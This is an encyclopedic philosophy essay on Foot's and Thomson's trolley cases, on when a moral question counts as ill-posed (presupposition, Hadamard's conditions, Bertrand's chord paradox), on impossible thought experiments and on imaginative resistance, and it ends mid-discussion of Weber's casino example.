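# Ill-posed moral dilemmas and the rejection of forced-choice trolley cases

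## The trolley cases and what they ask

A trolley case is a short imaginary story in which a runaway tram is about to kill several people, and somebody can save them only by doing something that kills fewer. The question is whether that person may do it. Moral philosophers have used such stories since 1967 to work out why killing is often wrong even when it would leave more people alive. David Edmonds reports in *Thought experiment 10* (2025) that the stories now also appear in psychology and neuroscience, on television and in the teaching of future officers at West Point.

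Most people who hear a trolley case answer it. Some refuse to choose, saying that the story leaves out something they would need to know or that there must be another way to save everyone. Other people think they are avoiding the question. It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what the cases are for, so it helps to start with the first one, which its author wrote with a particular puzzle in mind.

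### Foot's driver and Foot's judge

The first case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), by the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot. Parliament legalised abortion in most of the United Kingdom that same year. Catholic writers on abortion relied on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes what a person intends, either as a goal or as a means to it, from what the person merely foresees. It holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. On this view, a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not crush a child's skull to save a mother who will otherwise die in labour. To many non-Catholics this looked like sophistry. Foot wanted to know whether the doctrine had any merit, so she examined parallel cases about adults, whose right to life nobody disputes.

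One of Foot's cases is about a judge. Rioters demand a culprit for a crime and threaten to take bloody revenge on part of the community if they don't get one. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compares the judge with a pilot who must choose where to crash, then makes the parallel closer by replacing the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram. The driver can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot also gives the mob five hostages so that the numbers match. This report calls the tram case Driver. Foot thinks we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled at framing an innocent person, and she asks why we judge the two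 cases differently.

Foot argues that a judge's particular duty not to corrupt justice can't be the whole explanation, because we are still horrified if a private individual kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. Double effect explains the difference better, since the driver only foresees a death while the judge aims at one. Foot had once found arguments of this kind conclusive, but she now objects with the case of a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, where the process would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

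Her own answer relies on the difference between a negative duty to refrain from injuring people and a positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

### Transplant, Footbridge, Switch and Loop

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in a 1976 article, "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem". Most of the cases now well known are hers or her revised versions of Foot's.

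In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy person happens to have the right blood type, and the surgeon can kill him, share out his organs and save all five. The usual verdict is that the surgeon may not. (Foot had already asked why we may not kill people for "spare parts"; Thomson made a full story of it.)

Footbridge comes from the same article. You are standing on a bridge over the track, a trolley is heading for five people, and only a heavy weight in its path will stop it. The only one available is a very large man leaning over the railing. If you push him, he will die and the five will live. Nearly everyone thinks pushing him would be wrong.

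Nine years later, Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) added Switch. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to the track can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from the five and onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Thomson thinks the passer-by may throw the switch, and most people agree, though some are less comfortable about this than about Driver.

Loop is Switch with extra track that connects the side track back to the main line. A trolley turned onto the side track would come back around and hit the five, except that the man there is large enough to stop it with his body. Thomson again concludes that one may turn the trolley. She admits that some people feel more discomfort here, but can't believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference.

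Thomson built the last two cases to break particular explanations. Switch is aimed at Foot's. A driver who does nothing drives his trolley into five people and kills them, whereas a passer-by who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five people die. So the passer-by has to choose between killing one and letting five die, which is exactly the surgeon's choice. If killing one is always worse than letting five die, the passer-by must leave the switch alone, and Thomson takes it that he need not. (She had made the same move in 1976 with a passenger called Frank, whose story the lecture notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* reproduce.)

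Loop challenges an explanation borrowed from Kant, that the surgeon *uses* the healthy man while the passer-by uses nobody. Thomson tests for using by asking whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could have done so in Switch, but not in Transplant, because the organs would have vanished too. The agent could not have saved the five in Loop either, yet turning the trolley there still seems permissible to Thomson.

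### The trolley problem

In the academic literature, the trolley problem is the question of why people judge these cases differently when all of them set five lives against one. Popular accounts often treat it as the question of whether to pull the lever.

Thomson posed this demand in two versions. In 1976 she asked why the driver may turn his trolley when the surgeon may not cut up his healthy specimen. In 1985 she gave that question to Foot, calling it "Mrs. Foot's problem", and kept the name "trolley problem" for the question of why the *bystander* may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. The second is harder, because Foot's answer to the first is no help with it. Hallvard Lillehammer, in the introduction to *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays on the subject, records that Thomson later regretted having "muddied the water" by using one name for both, though she doubted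 that it had done any real harm. (By then she had already decided, in a 2008 article, that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.)

Lillehammer also describes a looser use of "the trolley problem", which he finds in the legal scholar Barbara Fried, a critic of the whole genre. Here the term means a way of doing moral philosophy through cases with a few people, a few possible actions, and outcomes that the author has fixed in advance. People who refuse to answer trolley questions are usually objecting to this method, whether or not the case involves a trolley.

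### What the author of a case does

A philosopher who writes such a case begins by stipulating facts, which means declaring them true in the story. Foot stipulates that the tram can take only two tracks and that anyone it meets will die. Thomson stipulates that the brakes have failed, that the banks are too steep for the workmen to escape, and that her surgeon is so good that the organs always take. Both joke about these stipulations. Thomson writes that "unfortunately, Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track. Foot retells an old puzzle about cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. She says that they should obviously sit down and wait until he grows thin, "but philosophers have arranged that floodwaters should be rising".

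The phrase "other things being equal" is also a blanket stipulation. In Thomson's example, it rules out the possibility that the five are Mafia members dressed as workmen who have tied the one real workman to the side track, hoping you will run him over.

Many of these details keep the option set small. This is the list of actions open to the agent, and in a trolley case it nearly always has two entries. Working brakes would add a third option to Driver. A willing donor would add one to Transplant, so in Thomson's 1985 version the surgeon asks the young man for his consent, and he refuses.

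Then the author asks for a verdict, meaning a moral judgement about what someone may, must or must not do in the case. Everybody Thomson asked about Driver told her that the driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought that he must. So two people who would both turn it can disagree about whether he has to. An answer to "What would you do?", the form in which many people first meet the question, isn't strictly a verdict, since people sometimes do what they think is wrong.

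The "usual verdicts" in this early literature are mostly what philosophers felt themselves or heard from people around them. *Case Study 2* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, collects the phrases Foot and Thomson use to report them: "surely", "it seems to me", "my own feeling". Not everyone agreed, even at the start. Foot thought it obvious that a doctor with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a little rather than to one who needs it all. Her colleague Elizabeth Anscombe replied in the same issue of the journal that she felt "a curious disagreement" about this. She argued that a doctor who saved the one would have wronged nobody.

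### How a case can refute a belief

Authors construct these cases to test general moral beliefs, and the largest dispute they address is between consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, so it is always right to bring about the best outcome. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures outcomes by welfare. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. In *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), Frances Kamm compares the cases to scientific experiments. The author constructs a situation in which one theory permits an act and its rival forbids it, then considers which answer seems correct. The cases are artificial for this reason, and Kamm adds that it would defeat the purpose to focus instead on making sure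 we always have other options in real life. Philosophers also dispute whether judgments about such far-fetched cases are evidence of anything.

A target belief is the general moral belief that a case is built to test or refute. In Transplant, it is the belief that killing one person to save five is always permissible. If that were true, the surgeon would be permitted to operate, since doing so would kill one to save five. But the surgeon may not operate, so the belief is false. One case is enough to refute it because the belief is about every killing of one to save five. Transplant doesn't show that such killings are always wrong, and anyone who accepts the usual verdict on Driver thinks some are permissible.

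The argument depends heavily on the stipulations. If transplants often failed, someone who held the target belief could agree that the surgeon must not operate and say that this is no exception to the belief, since the five would probably have died anyway. Thomson rules out this reply by making the surgeon infallible. A consequentialist might also say that people would stop going to doctors if doctors did this, and that more would die in the long run. Kamm rules out that reply by assuming outright that the killing produces the greater good. Someone who holds the belief can then accept that the surgeon may kill, give up the belief, or find something wrong with the case.

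The trolley cases also challenge people who reject consequentialism, as the philosopher Tom Hurka argued in a comment under John Holbo's blog post *Trolley Problems* (2010). Someone who rejects utilitarianism because it would be wrong to frame an innocent person to stop a riot will naturally explain the wrong by saying that killing is worse than letting die. But most non-utilitarians think one may turn the trolley, even though this kills one person to save five. The argument depends on Switch, because in Driver, as Foot and Thomson both see it, the alternative to killing one is killing five. Hurka thinks the case even counts somewhat in favour of utilitarianism, because it shows how complicated the alternative has to be. Holbo was less sure that it counts either way. Someone confident enough in a principle can keep it and accept the unwelcome verdict, and logic doesn't settle whether to give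 up the principle or the conflicting judgement about the case.

### Foot's doubt about her own case

Doubt about the stipulations is as old as the tram. In the same paragraph that introduces the driver, Foot remarks that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. He might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram hurtled by. She thought this told the driver and the judge apart. If the workman survives, the driver does not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar", whereas a judge whose victim proves hard to hang has to see to it that he dies some other way. Edmonds still explains the verdict on the switch along these lines: if the man on the side track got away in time, you would be delighted. (In the version Edmonds tells, ropes hold all six people to the rails, which makes a foothold rather harder to come by.)

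Foot still put the doubt aside, for two reasons. She was asking whether the difference between aiming at a death and foreseeing it matters in itself. If the judge's victim is certain to die while the driver's has a chance of surviving, a reader who judges the cases differently can't tell whether the aim or the chance is the reason. She was also writing about medicine, where some outcomes are so certain that she thought it "a mere quibble" to call them probable. She returned to the doubt near the end of the essay, when she discussed Dudley and Stephens, two sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy while adrift without food. She wrote that the certainties philosophers postulate hardly ever exist in real life, and that rescuers reached the two men soon after they ate the boy.

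## What makes a question ill-posed

Foot asked her question even though she doubted one of her own stipulations. A critic who says she shouldn't have asked it needs to explain how a question can be faulty. Logicians and mathematicians each have an explanation, and one fits moral cases better than the other.

### Questions that take something for granted

The linguist Lauri Karttunen, in *Presuppositions*, traces the subject back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, who asked "Have you lost your horns?" A more familiar version is "Have you stopped cheating?" Either reply misrepresents someone who has never cheated, because "yes" admits to past cheating and "no" suggests that the cheating continues.

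In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege noticed the same thing about statements. Anyone who says "Kepler died in misery" takes for granted that the name "Kepler" stands for somebody. Frege argued that the speaker doesn't assert this. Otherwise, the denial would be "Either Kepler did not die in misery, or the name stands for nobody". People who say "Kepler did not die in misery" don't mean that, because they also take Kepler's existence for granted.

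The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson built on this in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the definition that came out of his work: one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. So if France has no king, "The king of France is bald" is neither true nor false. Bertrand Russell had said in 1905 that such a sentence is false. Treating "I have stopped cheating" the same way would make "no" a true but badly misleading answer to "Have you stopped cheating?" from someone who never cheated. Robert Stalnaker later attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences, defining a presupposition as something the speaker expects everyone in the conversation to accept already. On any of these views, the sensible reply is "I never cheated."

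The usual test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and check which implications remain. "She has stopped cheating", "She hasn't stopped cheating" and "Has she stopped cheating?" all convey that she used to cheat, but only the first conveys that she no longer does.

### Direct and corrective answers

In 1976 Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel published a logic of questions, whose main definitions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. A direct answer is one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". It doesn't have to be true. If someone asks who was President of the USA in 1978, "Gerald Ford was" is a false direct answer. "Someone over three inches tall was" is true, but most theorists don't count it as an answer.

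A question presupposes any statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. For example, "Who was President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the USA had exactly one President that year. A corrective answer denies a presupposition. If someone asks whether there was a quorum at the meeting, "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer. Belnap and Steel don't count corrective answers as direct answers.

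One of the encyclopedia's examples closely resembles a trolley question: "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" Read as a request to pick from the list, it has three direct answers, all implying that Jones lives in one of those countries, so "none of them" is a corrective answer. But the same words can be read as a yes-or-no question, and then a person who knows that Jones lives in France can answer "no" without correcting anybody.

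A corrective answer is a claim, so it can be false. A cheat who is asked "Have you stopped cheating?" and replies "I never cheated" has given a corrective answer to a question that had nothing wrong with it. Silence and "I don't know" aren't corrective, because they don't deny anything.

Trolley cases add a complication, because whoever writes a story decides what is true in it. If a colleague asks whether you came by bus or by train, you can correct the question by saying that you walked, if you did. But if you reply to Driver that the driver could brake, you have only changed the story. A corrective answer to Driver must deny something that Foot could not make true by stipulating it. She could stipulate the number of tracks, but not that her stipulations were consistent, that she had mentioned every morally relevant fact, or that one of the two tracks was the right one to take.

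### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians use a stricter standard, which goes back to Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician who worked on the equations of physics. According to Gyenis (2013), in *Well Posedness and Physical Possibility*, a problem is well posed if a solution exists, if there is only one, and if the solution depends continuously on the data. (A sentence of Hadamard's own, on the quotations page *Jacques Hadamard*, calls a problem "correctly set" when its conditions determine one and only one solution. It leaves continuity out.)

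No numbers x and y satisfy both x + y = 2 and x + y = 3, so existence fails, while infinitely many pairs satisfy both x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4, so uniqueness fails. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008) traces this condition to work from 1898 on the straightest possible paths across certain curved surfaces. Some of these paths stay within a finite distance forever and others run off to infinity, and the slightest change in the starting direction can turn a path that stays into one that leaves. Because a physicist knows the starting conditions only approximately, a problem like this is not correctly posed as a problem in mechanics.

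In a moral case the stipulations play the part of the data, and the verdict is the solution. Existence then means that the question has at least one correct answer. Uniqueness means that the stipulations settle which answer it is. It fails if two readers can fill in the story differently, both respecting everything the author wrote, and arrive at different correct verdicts. (A unique verdict needn't pick out a unique act. If you may turn the trolley and may also leave it alone, the case can have a perfectly definite verdict, which is that both are permissible.)

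The continuity condition doesn't carry over to moral questions. If the large man in Footbridge would certainly survive the push with only a bruise, pushing him to save five lives looks permissible. If he would certainly die, nearly everyone thinks pushing him is wrong. Now suppose his chance of dying rises from zero to certainty in tiny steps. If every step has a verdict, and the only verdicts are "permissible" and "impermissible", the verdict must change at some step, so an arbitrarily small change in the data reverses the solution. The condition could be met only by giving the same verdict at both ends. This discontinuity can't be a defect in Footbridge, or almost every moral question about risk would have the same defect.

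Inside the story, the author can stipulate the exact chance of death, so Hadamard's reason for wanting continuity doesn't apply until somebody uses the verdict to make a real decision, where nobody knows the exact chance.

The analogy also fails because moral philosophers have no agreed equation. A mathematician can sometimes prove from an equation and data that a solution exists, but two philosophers can accept every stipulation in a case and still disagree about whether it has a correct verdict. An ill-posed problem can also describe a possible situation. Gyenis warns physicists against assuming otherwise, because what can happen is a different question from what observers can predict. For example, working out how warm each part of a metal bar was an hour ago from its temperatures now is ill-posed, because tiny measurement errors can cause large errors in the answer, but the bar did have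 some temperature an hour ago. Likewise, a person on a footbridge will do something, even if a philosopher's question about the case has no correct answer.

So for moral questions it is best to keep existence and uniqueness and drop continuity. An ill-posed question is one with no correct answer, or no single one, because of how its author set it up. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel similarly says that mathematicians call a problem ill-posed when it "requires but lacks a unique solution". Shackel points out that this covers two situations. Some problems are definite but still have no unique solution, like the pairs of equations above, and these can't be repaired. Others are vague or incomplete, and these can sometimes be split into several definite problems, each with its own solution.

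### Bertrand's chord

It isn't always obvious which of these has happened, or whether anything is wrong. The standard example is a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and someone picks a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

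The natural tool is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we know no reason to favour one. A chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre. Bertrand found three ways to apply the principle here.

- Fix one end of the chord and let the other end fall anywhere on the circumference. Draw the triangle with a corner at the fixed end. Its corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if it ends on the arc opposite the fixed end. The probability is 1/3.
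- Fix the direction of the chord and let its distance from the centre be anything from zero to a full radius. Half of those distances are short enough. The probability is 1/2.
- Let the midpoint of the chord fall anywhere inside the circle. It has to land in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the three answers were neither false nor exact, and that the question was ill-posed. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out that indifference requires only that the method treat all directions around the circle alike, and many methods besides Bertrand's three do that. One that always draws chords close to the centre gives a probability of 1, and one that always draws them near the edge gives 0.

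Unlike most later writers, the physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed with Bertrand in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor, and noticed that Bertrand's problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position. If the problem still has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either.

Jaynes showed that if the distribution of chords has to look the same for a large circle and for a smaller one inside it, the density of midpoints at distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q−2), for some positive number q. Adding up the density over the inner circle gives a probability of (1/2)^q for a longer chord. The first of Bertrand's methods doesn't fit this formula, so it is ruled out. The other two do fit, with q = 1 giving 1/2 and q = 2 giving 1/4.

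If the circle slides a distance b to one side under the same straws, a chord whose midpoint was at distance r from the old centre, in direction θ, has its midpoint at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. For the distribution to stay the same, r^(q−1) must equal |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for every b. This requires the exponent to be zero, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this with broom straws and a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction.

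Jaynes drew a general rule from this. People don't usually pose a problem seriously unless they think that it has an answer, so as a matter of courtesy we should presume that it has one until somebody proves otherwise. What the asker left out is then a clue, because the answer must not depend on it. (His list of things that Bertrand's problem fails to specify includes the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay.)

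Jaynes didn't think this always works. Suppose you know that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and you want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If every proportion of wine from a half to one is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from zero to one is equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could be independent of all of it.

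It is also doubtful that Jaynes solved Bertrand's own question. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that the same requirements about direction, size and position can produce any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how the chord is picked. If a straw lying across the circle marks the chord, sliding the circle changes the chord, but if you pick the chord by choosing points on the circle, it moves with the circle and the position requirement no longer rules anything out. Shackel makes a related objection, that Bertrand's wording doesn't mention lines that extend past the circle, so Jaynes solved a narrower problem. The dispute continues. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, proves that indifference can't by itself supply the notion of size it needs, which has to come from a description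 of how the chord is produced. On his view, an ill-posed question has as many answers as there are ways to complete it, and whether to call Bertrand's question solved or incomplete is largely a matter of taste.

The critics seem to be right about Bertrand's wording, since Jaynes got 1/2 from the straws, which he added himself. But his rule about silence is still useful for reading moral cases. Foot doesn't give the ages of the men on the tracks. A reader could complain that the case is incomplete, or could reason as Jaynes does that Foot presumably meant the verdict not to depend on their ages and would have mentioned them otherwise. The second reading gives a repaired version of the case, the nearest version without the alleged defect, in which age favours neither track, and this is surely the version Foot meant.

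If the verdict depends on a missing fact, a charitable reading can't change that. A reader who repairs a case may also end up answering a question nobody asked, like Jaynes with his straws, so it is only fair to say what they changed.

### Three ways to ask about the trolley

Whether a trolley question is ill-posed also depends on its wording. People often treat the following three as interchangeable.

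| Question | Direct answers | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Which should you do, turn the trolley or leave it? | You should turn it; you should leave it | One of the two is what you should do, and the other isn't |
| May you turn the trolley? | You may; you may not | You are able to turn it, and the case settles whether that is permissible |
| What would you do? | Any description of your own behaviour | There is a fact about how you would behave |

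"Which should you do?" is the easiest to reject. It works like the question about Jones when the reply has to come from the list. Somebody who can show that the list leaves out a better option, or that neither option is right, has a corrective answer. So does somebody who thinks that both are fine. The people who told Thomson that the driver may turn, but not that he must, could be in this position. If they think he may equally well stay on course, then neither "he should turn it" nor "he should leave it" is correct by their lights. (A looser sense of "should", meaning only "had better", would still presuppose that one option is better.)

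"May you turn the trolley?" is much harder to reject, because "you may not" is the denial of "you may". Objections that work against the other wording become reasons for answering yes or no here. If you can stop the trolley without killing anybody, then presumably you may not turn it onto the man, and the answer is no. If every option is wrong, the answer is no again, and you may not leave the trolley alone either. A critic can still say that the story is incoherent or leaves out a fact on which permission depends. A critic can also deny that moral questions ever have correct answers, but that is an objection to ethics in general.

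"What would you do?" is a question about your behaviour, so "I would freeze" and "I would scream at the workmen" answer it directly, even though neither is a moral verdict. It presupposes that there is a fact about how you would behave in an emergency you have probably never been in. You may have no idea what that fact is, but that doesn't make the question ill-posed.

A forced choice can hide the difference between thinking an option is permissible and thinking it is required. If a survey has only one button for turning the trolley and another for leaving it, a respondent who thinks both are permissible still has to press one, and their answer looks the same as that of someone who thinks the other option is wrong.

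### What can be wrong with a case

Most of the defects that critics allege in trolley cases and similar cases involve a false presupposition. The stipulations may contradict each other, leaving no possible situation to judge. The case may be under-described, omitting a fact that would change the verdict. The list of options may be incomplete, which matters most when the question is "Which should you do?" Even a complete list may contain no right answer, as would happen in a genuine moral dilemma, where the agent does wrong whatever she does.

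Impossible certainty is a less clear reason to call a question ill-posed. Foot stipulates that the workman will die if the tram turns, although in a real tunnel he might find a foothold. The stipulation is consistent, and an agent who somehow knew it to be true could have a definite duty. Critics object that nobody is ever in that agent's position, but they need further argument to conclude that the question has no answer.

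Many common complaints about trolley cases don't allege that the cases are ill-posed. A hard question can have exactly one correct answer that nobody has found, such as the prime factors of a very long number, so the complaint that trolley cases are too hard doesn't show that they are ill-posed. Disagreement doesn't show this either. Foot and Anscombe disagreed about who should get the scarce drug, and one of them may have been wrong.

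Another complaint, that the cases are unrealistic, doesn't show that they are ill-posed. A question about a frictionless slope is unrealistic too, and physics students still get its answer right or wrong. The computer scientist Robin Hill, writing on the *Communications of the ACM* blog in 2020, agrees that the trolley set-up is absurdly artificial, but also agrees with the philosopher Patrick Lin that the fakeness of thought experiments is no reason to reject ethics. Whether verdicts on artificial cases tell us anything about morality is a separate question.

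Hill thinks the trolley problem is for teaching, and that people who hope to solve it and program the solution into a car have misunderstood it. But whether a question is useful is separate from whether it has a single correct answer. Bertrand's question, for example, may have no single answer, yet it has been useful for well over a century.

A question can also be offensive without being ill-posed. "Have you stopped cheating?" is rude, but it has a correct answer if the person did cheat.

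## Stipulations that contradict each other or cannot be supposed

People who say "that could never happen" about a trolley case may mean that its stipulations contradict each other, which is about the worst flaw a case can have. But they may only mean that the story is unlikely, as Foot admitted her own tram case was.

### Kinds of impossibility

Suppose a dilemma stipulates that a driver can stop his tram before it reaches anyone, and also that the tram will kill somebody whatever he does. These stipulations logically contradict each other, so they cannot both be true.

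A metaphysical impossibility conflicts with what something essentially is, and it can be harder to spot. Weber (2021), in *Sind Gedankenexperimente in der praktischen Philosophie besonders?*, gives the example of gold. If having 79 protons is part of what makes an atom gold, there couldn't be a gold atom with 78. The phrase "gold atom with 78 protons" doesn't reveal the impossibility, and people used gold for thousands of years without knowing about it.

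A physical impossibility breaks the laws of nature. Einstein imagined one when he asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at light speed. Foot's case of the workman who finds no foothold breaks no law of nature, and it is only improbable that his death would be as certain as she stipulates.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, divides impossible cases differently. He calls a case deeply impossible if it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. A case is technically impossible if the laws allow it but nobody could bring it about. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, puts teletransportation in the second group. A scanner destroys your body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a copy out of new matter. Parfit thinks nobody will ever copy a brain exactly, but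 that the obstacle is only technical. Thomson's case of the surgeon whose transplants always succeed is technically impossible at worst.

Parfit doesn't dismiss deeply impossible cases either, since Einstein's question was worth asking. Whether the impossibility matters, he says, "depends entirely on our question".

### Wilkes on changing the background

Kathleen Wilkes thought philosophers often described impossible things without noticing. Her book *Real People* (1988) attacks the stories about splitting and transplanted people that philosophers use to study personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) sets out her argument and criticises it.

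Wilkes compares a thought experiment to a laboratory experiment. An experimenter changes one thing and holds everything else steady, because otherwise nobody can tell what produced the result. The author of a strange case also changes one thing, but biological facts depend on one another, so many others have to change with it, and the author doesn't say which. If people could split in two like amoebas, a university might double in size every few days, and we don't know what else would be different. Readers fill in the rest, and Wilkes thinks this is why they disagree about such cases.

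She argues that biology rules out transplanting half a brain in the world as we know it, and that if we imagine the operation in some other world, "we do not know what we would want to say about anything". She therefore wants thought experiments to respect current scientific theories, and advises philosophers of personal identity to study real cases instead.

One of Wilkes's examples is an iron bar floating on water. We can picture it easily, but a thing floats only if it is less dense than water, and iron is more than seven times as dense. She concludes that floating iron is logically impossible. Parfit calls it deeply impossible, which suggests he thinks the laws of nature rule it out. Who is right depends on whether something less dense than water could still be iron, but on either view, being able to picture a case doesn't show that it is possible.

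Parfit concedes part of the objection. If we imagine away the natural facts that our concepts take for granted, he says, the concepts "may simply fail to apply". But most people who imagine being teletransported have definite convictions about whether they would survive, and Parfit wanted to study those convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) agrees with Wilkes that missing background can spoil a case, but treats this as a reason to describe cases better rather than give them up.

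Her argument is stronger the more a case changes about the real world, and trolley cases change very little. Driver requires only a runaway tram and people on two tracks. Transplant is slightly more vulnerable to her argument, because a reader could reasonably ask why a hospital with an infallible surgeon can't grow a kidney. But the case is easy to repair, because Thomson only needs the transplants to succeed on this one occasion.

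### Which claim to reject

Roy Sorensen says in *Precis of Thought Experiments* that every thought experiment can be written as a small set of claims that are individually plausible but can't all be true, so to be consistent we must reject at least one. In *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, Mulder and Muller (2023) set out Sorensen's five claims for cases that refute a belief by describing something the belief wrongly rules out. The table applies them to Transplant.

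| Sorensen's claim | In Transplant | What someone who rejects it thinks |
|---|---|---|
| The target belief is true | Killing is permissible whenever more people survive as a result | The belief is false |
| The belief implies that something holds necessarily | It covers every possible killing of this kind | The belief is only about the world as it is |
| In the imagined situation, this would have a certain consequence | If a surgeon killed a man and gave his organs to five patients, the surgeon would be acting permissibly | Frightened patients would avoid hospitals, so fewer people would survive |
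| That consequence is impossible | A surgeon who did this couldn't be acting permissibly | The surgeon may operate, however shocking that is |
| The situation is possible | A surgeon could kill a man and give his organs to five patients | The case describes nothing possible |

(Some critics thought this was too much machinery for what is often a plain counterexample. In *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman*, Sorensen answers that he offered the scheme because it is useful, and that other formulations may do as well.)

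People who say "That could never happen" often mean to reject the second claim, though they sound as if they are rejecting the last. They think a moral principle only has to work in the real world. Weber points out that the mere possibility of a black swan doesn't refute someone who says that all swans are white. In the same way, Transplant can't refute a belief that covers only killings that actually happen. But if the belief is meant to explain what makes a killing permissible, it should also apply to a killing that nobody has yet had the chance to commit.

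In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, Walsh (2020) argues that the relevance of an outlandish case depends on the question being debated. Imaginary people who enjoy prison are irrelevant to whether a government may imprison people without trial, but they might matter to someone testing a general principle of morality.

Walsh also finds that Parfit relies on a restriction of this kind. Parfit argues that a 14-year-old girl who has a baby doesn't make things worse for that child by not waiting, because if she had waited, she would have had a different child. If humans could delay a pregnancy as kangaroos can, she could have had the same child later. Parfit's argument works only if we ignore this possibility, and Walsh thinks we should, because the question is what harm a real girl is responsible for. Foot and Thomson have more freedom than Parfit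 because they were asking about general principles.

Mulder and Muller found a gap in Sorensen's scheme. On David Lewis's standard account of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the A-situations most like the actual world. If no A-situation is similar enough to count, the conditional is automatically true, whatever B is. Sorensen's third claim could be true in this empty way, so all five of his claims could be true together. To restore the conflict, Mulder and Muller add a sixth claim, that if the imagined situation is possible and would have a certain consequence, that consequence is possible too. They can't imagine anyone arguing against this. Wilkes comes fairly close, though, when she says that in a very different world we wouldn't know what to say about anything. Transplant is too much like the actual world for that reply to be plausible.

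### Why authors can't stipulate moral truths

Thomson can stipulate that her surgeon never fails, but apparently not that it is morally permissible for him to cut up his patient. If she could, any author could refute any moral principle by declaring it false in a story. But readers accept much stranger things in fiction, such as talking mice, so it isn't obvious why morality should be different.

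David Hume noticed this in the eighteenth century. He thought readers cope easily with outdated factual beliefs in old books, but need "a very violent effort" to change their moral judgements to suit the author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the modern debate to this asymmetry. Tamar Gendler gave the puzzle its usual form in 2000, when she asked why we find it comparatively difficult to imagine worlds we consider morally deviant. Her explanation was mostly that we are unwilling to, because we suspect the author of recommending the deviant view for the real world. Franzén's *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* discusses a story in which Giselda kills her baby because it is a girl, and is right to do so. Readers can accept that she kills the baby, and even that everyone in her village approves, but they don't accept that she was right.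 Following Hume, Franzén explains the refusal by the connection between such judgements and our feelings.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imagination*, Brian Weatherson argued in 2004 that this resistance also arises outside morality, over mental states and over what things are made of or what kind of thing they are. An author can't turn a fork into a television just by calling it one, if it still looks and works exactly like a fork. Weatherson's explanation, roughly, is that some facts hold because of others. Once an author has settled the fork's shape and use, the author can't also choose whether it is a television. If the wrongness of an act likewise depends on what it does and why it is done, Thomson's description of the operation already settles whether the surgeon may operate, even if nobody yet knows the answer.

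Weber argues for a stricter rule, that a thought experiment may not assume different moral principles in different possible worlds. He objects to a case of Weatherson's that is modelled on cases about uncertain outcomes. In one of those cases, Justus is carrying €10,000 of charity money past a casino. He knows that a bet on the right number would turn it into €360,000 and do more good, but he should stay outside because he doesn't know which number will win.

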